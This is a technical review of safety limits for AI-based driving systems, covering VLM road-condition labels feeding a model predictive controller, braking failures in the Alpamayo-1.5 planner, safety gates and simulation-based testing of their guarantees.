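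The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model. Without further training, it got all four labels right in 42.5% of test images, the surface in 84.5% and the weather in 56.7%. They then fine-tuned it on 8,448 labelled images from the CARLA simulator, using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Afterwards it got all four labels right in 98.3% of images and the surface in 99.4%. The model takes 1.18 seconds to answer.

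A lookup table converts the surface label into μ. The visibility index o, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average of the other labels' scores, excluding artificial lighting during the day. For example, if clear weather and strong lighting each score 1 and night scores 0.5, the index for a clear, well-lit night is 2.5/3 = 0.83, which is the value the paper reports.

Averaging is a questionable choice, because daylight does not make up for dense fog. In the tests, the car stayed 41.3 m behind another vehicle in daytime fog, less than the 44.2 m it left on a clear night with partial lighting.

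### Three limits on the controller

The first limit is a shared friction budget. Braking or accelerating at a and turning with a sideways acceleration a_y must together satisfy

√(a² + a_y²) ≤ μg.

A car that takes a bend with a radius of 100 m at 50 km/h needs 1.93 m/s² of sideways acceleration. On snow, the total acceleration available is 1.96 m/s², which leaves only about 0.36 m/s² for braking.

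The second limit is the RSS minimum distance to the vehicle ahead, d_RSS, plus a margin for poor visibility:

d = d_RSS + (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α.

In d_RSS, the car's own braking now depends on the surface. It is the smaller of μg and the most the brakes can deliver. In the visibility margin, v is the car's speed, and the designer chooses d₀, τ and α. The margin is zero when o = 1.

The table shows how the surface label changes these limits at 20 m/s. The last column uses the response time, acceleration and front-car braking from the earlier RSS example (0.5 s, 2 m/s² and 8 m/s²) and assumes perfect visibility.

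| Surface label | μ | Hardest braking | Stopping distance | Minimum gap to a car at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 25 m | 13 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 3.9 m/s² | 51 m | 41 m |
| Snow | 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 102 m | 98 m |

The third limit keeps the car in its lane. If the car moves towards the lane edge at speed w, it will drift a further

wρ′ + w²/(2√((μg)² − a²))

before it can stop the sideways movement, where ρ′ is the response time for steering. This drift must be smaller than the space between the lane edge and the nearest corner of the car. Braking uses up grip and lengthens the drift. On snow, a car that drifts at 1 m/s needs 0.25 m to stop drifting if it is not braking and 0.40 m if it is braking at 1.5 m/s², plus the distance it covers during the response time.

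A model predictive controller works within these limits. Twenty times a second, it simulates the car several steps ahead and searches for the commands that best keep the car to its lane, target speed and desired gap. It carries out the first command and starts again. The VLM is slow, but it never delays steering or braking because it runs separately and the controller uses its latest labels.

The controller also penalizes taking bends too fast. The penalty is proportional to the square of v²|κ| − ημg whenever that quantity is positive, where κ is the curvature of the road ahead and η is the share of the grip that the car may use for turning. This makes the car slow down before a snowy bend, but it is only a preference that the controller weighs against others, such as keeping to the target speed.

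### Results in CARLA

Yang and colleagues tested the system in 66 scenarios in CARLA, three times each. An urban map covered speeds of 40 to 60 km/h, and a second map with motorway sections covered 70 to 90 km/h. In the hardest group, the vehicle ahead braked sharply to a standstill. The car had to stop behind it without leaving the lane or entering a minimum gap, so a run could fail without a collision.

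The paper compares four controllers. The base controller had none of the three limits. The fixed-limit controller had all three but always assumed a dry road and perfect visibility. VLM-MPC, an earlier design, uses a VLM to adjust the controller's target speed, following distance and priorities, but not its safety limits. The table gives the share of successful runs when the vehicle ahead braked.

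| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, heavy rain at night | Snow, clear night | All 54 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 50.0% | 5.6% | 51.9% |
| VLM-MPC | 100% | 77.8% | 50.0% | 75.9% |
| Fixed limits | 100% | 94.4% | 50.0% | 81.5% |
| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On snow, the fixed-limit controller braked and steered as if the road were dry and slid out of the lane. This is good evidence that the friction value matters. The comparison with VLM-MPC is less fair because that design originally controlled only speed and distance, so the researchers added a simple steering controller. All 13 of its failures were steering failures, and it never came close to hitting the vehicle ahead.

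Two useful comparisons are missing. A controller that always assumed snow would have shown how much time the adaptation saves on dry roads. A small image classifier trained on the same pictures would have shown whether the task needs a VLM.

Another group of scenarios had no vehicle ahead and varied only the road surface. Every controller completed the dry and wet runs. On snow, the base and fixed-limit controllers completed 6 of 18 runs, all at the lowest speed on each map, and VLM-CASE completed all 18. It averaged 44 km/h on snow and 59 km/h on dry roads, so the journey took about a third longer, which seems reasonable on snow.

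With VLM-CASE, the smallest gap between the side of the car and the lane edge in each snow run averaged 0.18 m. This measurement ignores the car's heading. When a 4.7 m long car is angled 5° to the lane, its corner reaches about 0.2 m further out, so a corner may have crossed the line in some runs counted as successes.

In the third group, the vehicle ahead kept a constant speed and only visibility changed. All the controllers completed every run. VLM-CASE increased its average gap from 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit night, while VLM-MPC stayed about 51 m behind in all conditions. According to the paper, a moderate loss of visibility adds only a small margin, but its formula adds a large one because α is at most 1. A well-lit night, with an index of 0.83, produced more than 60% of the increase in gap.

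The researchers also tested each adaptation separately when the vehicle ahead braked. With only the friction value adapting, the car succeeded in every snow run and in 17 of the 18 wet runs. With only the visibility margin adapting, it succeeded in every wet run and in half of the snow runs. The researchers conclude that the two adaptations complement each other. The evidence for friction is strong, but the evidence that the visibility margin helps on the wet road rests on the one run that failed without it.

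In that failure, the car followed more closely, so it had to brake harder and had too little grip left to hold its heading. Seeing the vehicle too late was not the cause. Any larger gap would have helped, whatever the reason for keeping it.

### What the guarantee depends on

Yang and colleagues describe the car's motion as "bounded by a formal safety model at all times". *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey also from 2026, says instead that designs that use language to set a controller's parameters give up the formal guarantees of classical model predictive control. The limits of VLM-CASE can protect the car only if the real road offers at least as much grip as the label implies.

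If the VLM labels a snow-covered road as dry, a car traveling at 20 m/s may wait until it is 25 m from a stationary obstacle before it brakes, and it hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. In one of the paper's experiments, the version that adapted only to visibility treated every surface as dry, and it failed in 9 of 18 snow runs.

The fine-tuned model chose the wrong surface in 6 of the 1,056 test images, an accuracy of 99.4%. With one label every two seconds, this error rate would produce a wrong label about every six minutes. The paper does not report which surfaces the model confused. The accuracy figure counts all errors equally, although labelling a dry road as snow only slows the car and the opposite error can cause a crash.

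*Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing* (2026) handles uncertain labels more carefully than VLM-CASE. Its system computes an expected friction value from the probability of each surface, and uses it only as a starting point for an estimate based on the car's measured motion. These measurements come too late to replace the camera, but they can show that a label was wrong, a check that VLM-CASE lacks.

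An expected value is still not cautious enough for a safety limit. If the camera software assigns a probability of 70% to dry road and 30% to snow, the expected friction is 0.62 and the calculated stopping distance is 33 m, but on snow the car would need 102 m. A safer rule, following PURSS (the extension of RSS to uncertain perception), would use the lowest friction among the plausible labels.

The surface can also change between updates. If snow comes into view just after the camera has taken an image, the next image follows two seconds later, and the model's output takes another 1.18 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels about 64 m in that time, still using the old label. Because the camera looks ahead, the new label may still arrive in time on a straight road, but perhaps not after a bend or the crest of a hill. A single label also cannot describe a dry road with a patch of snow further on.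 Each CARLA scenario kept the same conditions throughout, so the tests did not examine such changes.

A change of label can leave the controller without any admissible command. Suppose a car follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, more than twice the 13 m that the dry-road label requires in the table above. If the label changes to snow, the required gap rises to 98 m. The following-distance limit compares the gap with the speeds and doesn't include the command, so even full braking violates it at that moment. RSS requires the car to brake in this situation until the distance is safe again. The VLM-CASE paper lists keeping a safe action always available as one of the problems to solve, but it contains no proof that one always exists and no fallback manoeuvre.

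The formula for the following distance also wrongly assumes that all the grip is available for braking. In the snowy bend described earlier, a car that enters at 50 km/h and brakes with only the grip not used for turning needs about 69 m to stop, while the formula assumes 49 m. The penalty for fast cornering makes this situation less likely but does not rule it out.

Finally, visibility affects only the distance the car keeps from a vehicle it has already detected. When it has detected none, the controller switches off the following rule, so fog no longer limits the car's speed. The car could therefore approach a stopped lorry hidden in the fog at its full target speed. Adding the hypothetical obstacle from the earlier fog example would prevent this and would require only an estimate of visibility in metres.

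### Labels outside the simulator

Yang and colleagues trained and tested the VLM on images from one simulator, CARLA. Its roads have no snow, so they laid a snow texture over the surface and reduced the friction to match. They also calibrated the lookup table to the simulator, so a correct label always gave the correct friction. On real roads, friction also depends on the tyres and on whether the snow is fresh, packed or melting. The labels do not include ice, on which friction is often around 0.1, or "cannot tell". The researchers acknowledge that a real car would need new tests of both the image recognition and the friction values.

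Snow is easy to recognise in real images. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested several VLMs on 509 dashcam-style clips. The models detected winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy, but accidents with only 51% to 79%. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), an earlier Qwen model identified every snowy scene and over 90% of clear ones, but mistook some rainy scenes for clear weather. A similar mistake about the road surface would set the assumed stopping distance to 25 m when the car needs 51 m.

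Recognising the weather is also easier than judging the road. A cleared road through a snowy landscape may be dry, and a road under a blue sky may be icy. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) combined weather data with conventional image classifiers trained on about 22,000 hand-labelled images from roadside cameras in New York State. This method distinguished six road conditions with 81.5% accuracy on cameras that were not in the training data. The task differs from the one in VLM-CASE, but 81.5% is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar roads than 99.4%.

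Other tests raise doubts about whether VLMs base their answers on the image at all. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) digitally added fog, rain or snow to 24 real photographs of clear days. They asked six open VLMs yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. On average, the models changed their answer in only 29% of cases, and in 26% when snow was added. The right answer to some questions stays the same in any weather, so these figures are not error rates. But the least responsive model changed only 13% of its answers, and it was right about clear scenes just 37% of the time because it answered yes too often.

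The models also gave confident driving advice when they received a blank image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found similar behaviour in a test of 12 models on damaged or missing images. VLM-CASE's software checks only whether the labels are permitted, so it would accept "dry, clear, day, none" from the VLM even if dirt covered the camera.

These results do not rule out the design. In VLM-CASE, the model describes what is visible and the controller makes the driving decision. Description is the easier task for such models. In the adverse-weather test by Gangisetty and colleagues, the best model answered 93% of questions about the general scene correctly, but no model exceeded 75% on questions about hazards. Fine-tuning may also make a model give more weight to the road surface, but only tests on real images from roads and cameras absent from the training data can show whether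 it does.

### Features, added constraints and graded risk

A simpler way to use a vision-language model is to feed its internal description of the scene into the planner. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tried this with a planner for recorded drives from Waymo, adding features from DINOv2 and from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The average distance between the planned and actual paths over five seconds rose from 3.35 to 4.34 m, and a score based on human ratings of safe driving fell from 7.34 to 6.79. The researchers suspect that such features summarise the whole scene and lose the exact positions a planner needs. They tried only one way of adding the features, so the result doesn't show that the features are useless for planning.

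In a second experiment, a different planner received written instructions, such as to stop at the kerb before a crosswalk. The instructions prevented a few absurd plans that led far off the road. Excluding about twenty of the worst scenes, the average error was 2.88 m without instructions and 2.93 m with them, so the typical plan did not improve. People had also written the instructions after seeing what the driver did, so the planner got hints that a real passenger could not provide.

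*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to add constraints to a robot arm's safety filter. Given the names of the objects on a table and the object in the robot's hand, the model may output that the arm must keep a cup of water upright and must not move it above a laptop. For a delicate object, the filter also reduces how fast the arm may approach the boundary of the safe set.

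In 40 test movements, the arm never violated these constraints. With a filter for collisions alone, a cup of water was in a forbidden position 42% of the time in the scene with the laptop and books. The test measured whether the arm obeyed constraints that the language model had produced, so it does not show that they covered every danger. But if the model omits a constraint, the collision limits still apply, whereas in VLM-CASE a wrong label can loosen the limits that prevent a crash.

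Labels also create sudden jumps, such as the one from 13 to 98 m. The filter in *CRA* grades risk continuously instead. It gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for kinetic energy, the danger of falling, sharpness and heat. If r₁ to r₄ are these scores, the total risk is

φ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄).

A higher φ makes the filter steer the robot away from the object more strongly. A factor with no evidence defaults to 0.25, so an object with no evidence for any of the four factors gets φ = 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. Objects that lidar detects but the camera can't identify stay on the map as obstacles. VLM-CASE lacks both of these sensible precautions.

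Grading is also difficult, because someone must decide what the numbers mean. When the robot passed a stationary object at 0.2 and then at 0.8 m/s, its kinetic energy relative to the object rose sixteenfold, but the risk score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463. The evidence for driving is also limited, since the filter controlled a simulated robot in a restaurant and the paper reports no collision rates. A continuous scale for friction would at least measure a physical quantity, which engineers could check against braking tests. Yang and colleagues list a continuous mapping as a next step, but it would only smooth the limits and would not make a wrong estimate any safer.

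## Learned driving models and the separate checks around them

A vision-language-action (VLA) model plans the car's path as well as describing the road. Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from Nvidia, takes images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation of what the car should do and generates a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. In October 2026, Matteo Cercola, Katie Luo, Simone Formentin and Marco Pavone, who works at Nvidia, tested it on simulated streets where a stationary object blocks the lane. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, they report that 58.1% of the model's plans ran into the space the object occupied.

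### The same street with and without an obstacle

A plan like this can have three causes. The model may not register the obstacle, it may be unable to produce a braking plan, or it may be able to do both but the obstacle has too little influence on the plan. To tell these apart, the researchers built pairs of scenes in CARLA. The scenes in each pair had the same street, rendering and recent car motion, but only one contained the obstacle. The researchers used 144 scenes with an obstacle at six sites and 91 at six new sites that looked different. The obstacles were 8 to 30 m ahead, and the model normally generated six plans per scene. At the new sites, 65.0% of the plans intruded.

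The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal image features. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the classifier scores the one with the obstacle higher 99.8% of the time. The features therefore contain information about whether an obstacle is present, yet the model still produced intruding plans for every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m away. The researchers do not claim that the part of the model that generates the trajectory uses this information, and the classifier does not show that it does.

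Most plans at 8 m braked almost to a standstill, but too late. Braking could not have prevented all of these intrusions, because 8 m is too short a distance for some of the obstacles. Judging by the researchers' later tests, about a quarter of the intrusions at the first six sites were unavoidable for this reason.

### Past speed and obstacle distance

Cercola and colleagues also examined 273 moments from real recordings in which the car was moving and a stationary object was 8 to 45 m ahead. The distance the model planned to travel had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and the car did not have to brake for them, so a good driver's plan would hardly have depended on them either.

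Removing one input at a time gives better evidence. In 120 clips, withholding the record of recent motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. In another 120 clips, which Nvidia had flagged as unusual because of roadworks or dense crowds, it changed the distance about twelve times as much. Part of this gap is expected, because any planner needs the car's speed. Replacing the model's written reasoning had the smallest effect.

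In another CARLA test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead until it stood sideways across the lane. The share of the model's explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the model then planned almost the same movement as before, with the planned distance increasing by 0.41 m.

This is probably because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed. In nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, the researchers found only a handful of frames that met their strict definition of this situation. A model trained on such recordings has few examples to learn from, and can score well by predicting that the car will stay at about its current speed.

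### Collisions in closed loop

The model might correct a bad plan as it gets closer to an obstacle, so the researchers let Alpamayo-1.5 drive in AlpaSim, replanning repeatedly as it approached. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in the car's lane in 24 scenes, front collisions rose from 6 to 19. At the decisive moments the obstacle was still 8 to 24 m away, and braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², which is gentler than most drivers brake for a red light, would have been enough.

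An inserted vehicle might look unnatural to the model, so a second test used vehicles already in the recordings. The vehicle in front either drove on or stopped at a position it had occupied in the recording. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle, the model drove about 2 m/s slower than when the vehicle drove on, but still hit it in 13 of them.

The model scores much better on ordinary test scenes. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that when the developers of that competing model reran Alpamayo-1.5 in AlpaSim, they counted at-fault close encounters in 11.0% of cases. Few such scenes require braking for a stopped vehicle, so an average over them barely measures this failure.

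Senna has the same problem as Alpamayo-1.5. It chose "decelerate" or "stop" in 12% of the CARLA scenes whether or not an obstacle was present, although it often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Nvidia has since announced a successor to Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo 2 Super, which the study did not test. According to Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the new model has 32 billion parameters instead of 10 billion and receives images from all around the car.

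### Steering the plan while the model generates it

Alpamayo-1.5 generates a trajectory by flow matching. It starts from random numbers and turns them into a trajectory in a series of small steps, with the network supplying the direction of each step. Cercola and colleagues left the network unchanged and added a second push:

x_next = x + Δt·v(x) − η·∇E(x).

Here x is the unfinished trajectory and v(x) is the network's direction. E is a penalty for unsafe trajectories, ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η sets the strength of the push. The most important part of the penalty is, in slightly simplified form, a weighted average over the trajectory of

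max(0, r − d_safe)²,

where r is the distance travelled so far. The safe distance d_safe is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus half the obstacle's length, the length of the car in front of its reference point, and a buffer. If d_safe is 13 m, a point 10 m along the road costs nothing, one at 16 m costs 9 and one at 25 m costs 144. Other terms discourage strong acceleration, reversing and jerky motion.

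The penalty is a soft constraint because it only competes with the network's own direction, and no later step rejects a finished plan that still goes too far. In the study, η also returned to zero towards the end of the process, so the network largely determined the last steps alone. There is no proof that the plan will stop short of the obstacle, even if the obstacle's position is known exactly. By contrast, a safety filter based on a control barrier function does not pass a command that breaks its limit, as long as its optimisation has a solution.

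With the obstacle's true position and size, the penalty reduced intrusions from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first six sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. All the remaining intrusions at the first six sites involved obstacles 8 m away. The model can therefore produce a braking plan, so the best explanation for the failure is that the obstacle only weakly influences the plan.

In the closed-loop test with the stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 of 24 runs to none. The smallest gap in each run had a median of 18 m, which is very cautious and would annoy drivers behind. The researchers say they made the intervention conservative on purpose. More importantly, the penalty was always on and used exact positions from the simulator, which no real car has.

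On the real recordings, the planned distance now correlated at 0.68 with the distance to the object and at 0.18 with speed. This reversal follows largely from the definition of the penalty, which includes the distance to the object.

The penalty added 3.8 milliseconds to a planning time of 2.3 seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels more than 34 m in 2.3 seconds, so the model itself would have to plan much faster to be used on the road.

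### Reading the obstacle from the model's own features

The researchers then tested whether the model's internal features could replace the exact positions. They trained small readouts on these features to estimate whether an obstacle was in the way and how far away it was. The table shows the results at the new CARLA sites.

| Source of the obstacle's position | Plans that intruded |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.0% |
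| Summary statistics of the image features, one camera | 28.6% |
| Summary statistics, with a telephoto camera added | 18.5% |
| Readout that preserves positions in the image, one camera | 11.7% |
| Exact position and size | 6.0% |

Summary statistics discard where in the image each feature lies. The readout based on them overestimated short distances, so the penalty set the stopping point too far ahead. The readout that preserved positions was wrong by 2.2 m on average and recognised 81% of the hazards. It did not shorten the plans on empty roads, but only 12 scenes at the new sites were empty.

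These readouts failed on images from AlpaSim. The one for detecting obstacles, trained on CARLA's computer graphics, could no longer tell scenes with a hazard from scenes without one. Retraining on AlpaSim images restored detection and distance estimates, but the readout still distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. A car that relied on it would brake for ordinary traffic. The result of no collisions in 24 scenes therefore applies only to a car that is given the obstacle's location.

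The model's written reasoning was little help as a trigger. Adding it to the better readout raised the share of hazards recognised by 0.9 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 16.7 points.

### Choosing among finished plans

A check that needs less computation would let the model finish several plans and discard any that hit something. This works only if at least one plan is safe. Cercola and colleagues report that in 21.5% of real scenes none of the six plans was safe, so choosing among them could not have helped. Their penalty resolved 91% of these scenes because it changes the plans during generation.

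The 21.5% is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same paper. In the 273 moments from real recordings, only 2.5% of plans intruded when the model had its normal camera input. If all six plans had failed in 21.5% of those moments, at least 21.5% of all plans would have intruded. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is unclear how often selection would fail in practice, though it will fail whenever none of the candidates is safe.

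A much larger set of candidates makes that less likely. In *AXE* (2026), Lim, Lee and colleagues describe such a design from the South Korean university KAIST, which they entered in a competition that Nvidia organised with two research groups (NVIDIA, *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge*, 2026). Their planner always chooses from the same 8,192 trajectories, which they obtained by grouping recorded drives. A model that tends to keep the car at its present speed cannot remove the braking trajectories from this list, though it can still give them poor scores.

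A neural network scores each trajectory for collisions, staying on the road, progress and similarity to human driving. A separate gate tests each trajectory in two ways:

- For 4 seconds, the corners of the car must stay on ground that the perception software considers drivable with a probability of at least 0.6.
- For the first second only, the car's outline must not overlap any detected object, assuming that the object keeps its predicted velocity. The gate doubles the size of pedestrians and bicycles.

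The gate's one-second object test is too short to ensure that the car can still stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 17 m from a stopped vehicle. A trajectory that keeps this speed covers 15 m in the first second and passes the test, although the car needs 18.75 m to stop at 6 m/s². The gate therefore accepts a plan when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The network's collision score covers the next 4 seconds and may still rule out the plan, but safety then depends on the learned score rather than the gate.

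A trajectory that fails the gate ranks below those that passed, but it is not excluded. The best 256 go on to a second round of scoring, and if fewer than 256 passed, failed ones fill the remaining places. The description of the second round mentions no further penalty, so a failed trajectory could still be selected.

The gate also relies on the same bird's-eye view of the scene as the planner. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can fail to account for undetected objects and vehicles approaching from behind, and that the planner may drive through a red light. They report no closed-loop results, so their paper doesn't show how many collisions the gate prevents.

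### Does the check need its own perception?

In another competition entry, *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026), Shu, Hong and Guo measured what happens when a check shares the planner's perception. They kept an existing camera-based planner unchanged and added safeguards around it. A lighter version of their system won one of the competition's two tracks.

In 3,625 five-second scenes, the number with an at-fault collision or a road exit fell from 103 to 45. Basic safeguards that use only the planner's own outputs, such as stopping behind a vehicle ahead and keeping the plan on the predicted road, accounted for 13 of this reduction of 58. Most of the improvement came from a second trajectory generator, trained with accurate maps to keep 15 cm away from the road edge. When the planner left the road, it was usually by a few decimetres at places where its own map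 still showed road, so a check against that map could not detect the error.

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, gave their check its own perception. A separate object detector, trained on general photographs, looks for road users in the front camera image. Software then estimates the gap d along the planned path and the speed c at which it is closing, and calculates the braking required:

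a_req = c²/(2g), where g = d − 2.5 m − 0.4 s·c.

This is the stopping-distance formula with a buffer of 2.5 m and a delay of 0.4 seconds. If the required deceleration a_req exceeds 3 m/s², the rule slows the car along its planned path, regardless of the speed the learned model outputs. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s begins to brake 46 m away from it.

With the rule, the average number of AlpaSim scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11 out of 150. Without it, the car hit something in front of it in 77 of 300 runs, and in 64% of those collisions the final plan contained no braking. This agrees with the Alpamayo study, which used a different learned model.

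In the first set of runs, braking increased the number of scenes in which another vehicle rear-ended the car from 15 to 25. The simulator does not count these collisions as the car's fault, but the people inside would still feel them. Half of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions in that set involved obstacles about 2 m to the side of the planned path. The rule considers only a corridor 1.3 m to each side, which Hiratsuka and colleagues had narrowed to avoid needless braking. They had also tuned the thresholds on the same 150 scenes, so the benefit may be smaller on other scenes.

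The two entries used different planners and scenes, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a simple rule with its own detector can catch errors that a check on the planner's outputs would miss. Neither offers a guarantee, because the separate detector can also miss an object.

### What Waymo discloses

Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes "a separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory violates a limit or risks a collision.

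The company also says that this validation layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, unlike the lidar monitor, which has 32 lines of code and which its designers could prove correct. A learned component can misjudge whether a plan respects a physical limit, even if the limit itself is exact.

Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that one part of its main model both generates the trajectories and produces signals for validating them. Both outputs draw on the same processing of camera, lidar and radar data. If that processing misses a pedestrian, the plan and the validation signals may both be wrong. The post does not say whether the layer has another source of information about the scene.

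Outsiders cannot judge the validation layer from these descriptions, which omit the limits it enforces, how often it rejects a plan and what the car does after a rejection. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that result reflects the sensors, maps, driving model and validation layer together.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. The Alpamayo results make his claim plausible, but the article gives no figures for the comparison. The claim also suits Waymo because, as the article notes, strict safety standards would favour a company with its head start.

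### What Nvidia discloses

Nvidia's Halos is a collection of safety products that includes chips, an operating system, in-car software and evaluation tools. A diagram in a product brief (NVIDIA, 2025) shows how they should work together. An end-to-end model proposes a plan, and safety guardrails check it. A conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning prepares a fallback plan, and the car carries out one of the two.

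According to TechInformed (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low. This switch therefore depends on how the evaluator measures confidence. If it measured agreement among sampled plans, it would assign high confidence to six plans that all drove into the same obstacle.

In June 2026 NVIDIA described the guardrails in Halos OS, its software for the car, as deterministic, rule-based functions, and listed automatic emergency braking among the safety features. As described, the guardrails are closer to a conventional safety filter than Waymo's layer is. In that description, NVIDIA did not give the rules or say whether they include the Safety Force Field.

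The collisions in the Alpamayo study show what kind of plan the guardrails would have to stop, not how a car with Nvidia's software drives. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that Nvidia intends Alpamayo as a "teacher" in the cloud, with smaller versions in cars alongside the safety software. The company's NVIDIA DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, likewise combines a safety-certified system with one that runs Alpamayo.

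Outside organisations have examined parts of Halos. The testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified Nvidia's development process and an earlier version of its operating system. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, reports that TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety planning and test strategy for Nvidia's driverless system. These reviews are useful evidence about the quality of the engineering, but as described they did not measure how many dangerous plans the guardrails stop or how often the guardrails brake unnecessarily. The framework gives an illustrative target of at most one unnecessary emergency braking at high speed in 10,000 hours, but reports no result for it.

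Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory, which checks whether other companies have integrated Halos correctly. An outside accreditation board has approved the laboratory, and Nvidia quotes certification bodies that expect to use the laboratory's reports. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in other companies adopting Halos.

The failure to brake came to light because researchers can download Alpamayo and run it in AlpaSim. An obvious next test would be to repeat the 24 scenes with the guardrails switched on. That would require access to the guardrails, but Nvidia's open platform for Alpamayo consists of models, data, simulation and training tools.

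## How the guarantees can be tested in simulation

To interpret a crash in simulation, engineers need to know which of the safety filter's assumptions held at the time. Suppose researchers reran the 24 AlpaSim scenes with a filter switched on, and the car still hit a stopped vehicle. If the filter had the vehicle's exact position and all its other assumptions held, the collision would prove that the mathematics or the software was wrong. If perception had missed the vehicle, the collision would not invalidate the safety proof, but it would show what happens when one of the proof's assumptions fails.

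A simulator contains the true state of the whole scene, so in every cycle it can record how the reported distance compares with the true one, how the braking the filter assumed compares with the braking the tyres delivered, and whether other road users stayed within the limits the filter assumes.

### Conformance tests and degradation tests

A conformance test simulates conditions that satisfy every assumption of the proof and checks for violations of the guarantee, such as a collision or an exit from the safe set. A single violation shows that the proof or its implementation is wrong. Runs without violations make a programming error less likely, but they don't strengthen the proof, which already covers every case that satisfies the assumptions.

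The most useful conformance tests put the car at the edge of the safe set. A car travelling at 15 m/s with brakes that deliver exactly 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop. If the obstacle is exactly that far away, a one-cycle delay that the designers forgot will cause a collision, but if it is 40 m away, the car will still stop in time and the mistake will go unnoticed.

A degradation test breaks one of the guarantee's assumptions by a known amount to measure how much margin the design has and how bad the outcome is once that margin runs out. A collision in such a test does not refute the guarantee, because the guarantee applies only when its assumptions hold.

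The choice of simulator also affects which errors a test can detect. The vehicles in Xu and colleagues' roundabout simulation moved exactly as the filter's model predicted. Such a simulation is ideal for a conformance test, but it cannot reveal an error in the vehicle model.

### A test for each assumption

The table gives both tests for each of the six assumptions behind the guarantee. The last column shows the expected result of one degradation test, for a filter that has no margins and starts full braking 18.75 m from a stopped obstacle.

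| Assumption | Conformance test | Degradation test | Example at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle model is correct | Roads on which the brakes reach at least 6 m/s² | Less grip | Brakes reach 5 m/s²: impact at 6.1 m/s |
| Perception is accurate | Errors up to the stated bound | Larger errors, missed objects, phantom objects | Distance 2 m too long: 4.9 m/s |
| Others stay within bounds | The most aggressive behaviour the bounds allow | Harder braking, closer cut-ins, faster pedestrians | Obstacle rolls towards the car at 1 m/s: 5.6 m/s |
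| The car starts in a safe state | Starts on the boundary | Starts outside it | Start at 18 m: 3.0 m/s |
| An admissible action exists | Count the cycles without one, which should be zero | Add constraints that conflict | Does not fail with a single obstacle |
| The computation finishes in time | Delays up to the allowance | Longer delays | 0.29 s late: 7.2 m/s |

A friction sweep repeats one scene at many levels of grip. Impact speed rises fastest when grip first drops below the assumed value. Losing the first 1 m/s² of braking leads to an impact at 6.1 m/s, and losing another 1 m/s² adds only 2.5 m/s. Most of the runs should therefore use grip slightly below the assumed value. Yang and colleagues tested only three levels of grip, so their runs without a vehicle ahead do not show at what level between a wet road and snow the controller that assumed a dry road begins to fail.

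**Perception.** The simplest way to test perception errors is to take the true positions from the simulator and falsify them before they reach the controller. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a car that had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without errors and 9,661 in which they could inject one of six types:

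- a wrong distance, by the same random percentage for all vehicles
- a wrong direction, by 5° to 25°
- a phantom vehicle
- a missed vehicle
- a blind region 40° to 60° wide
- a delay of about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds

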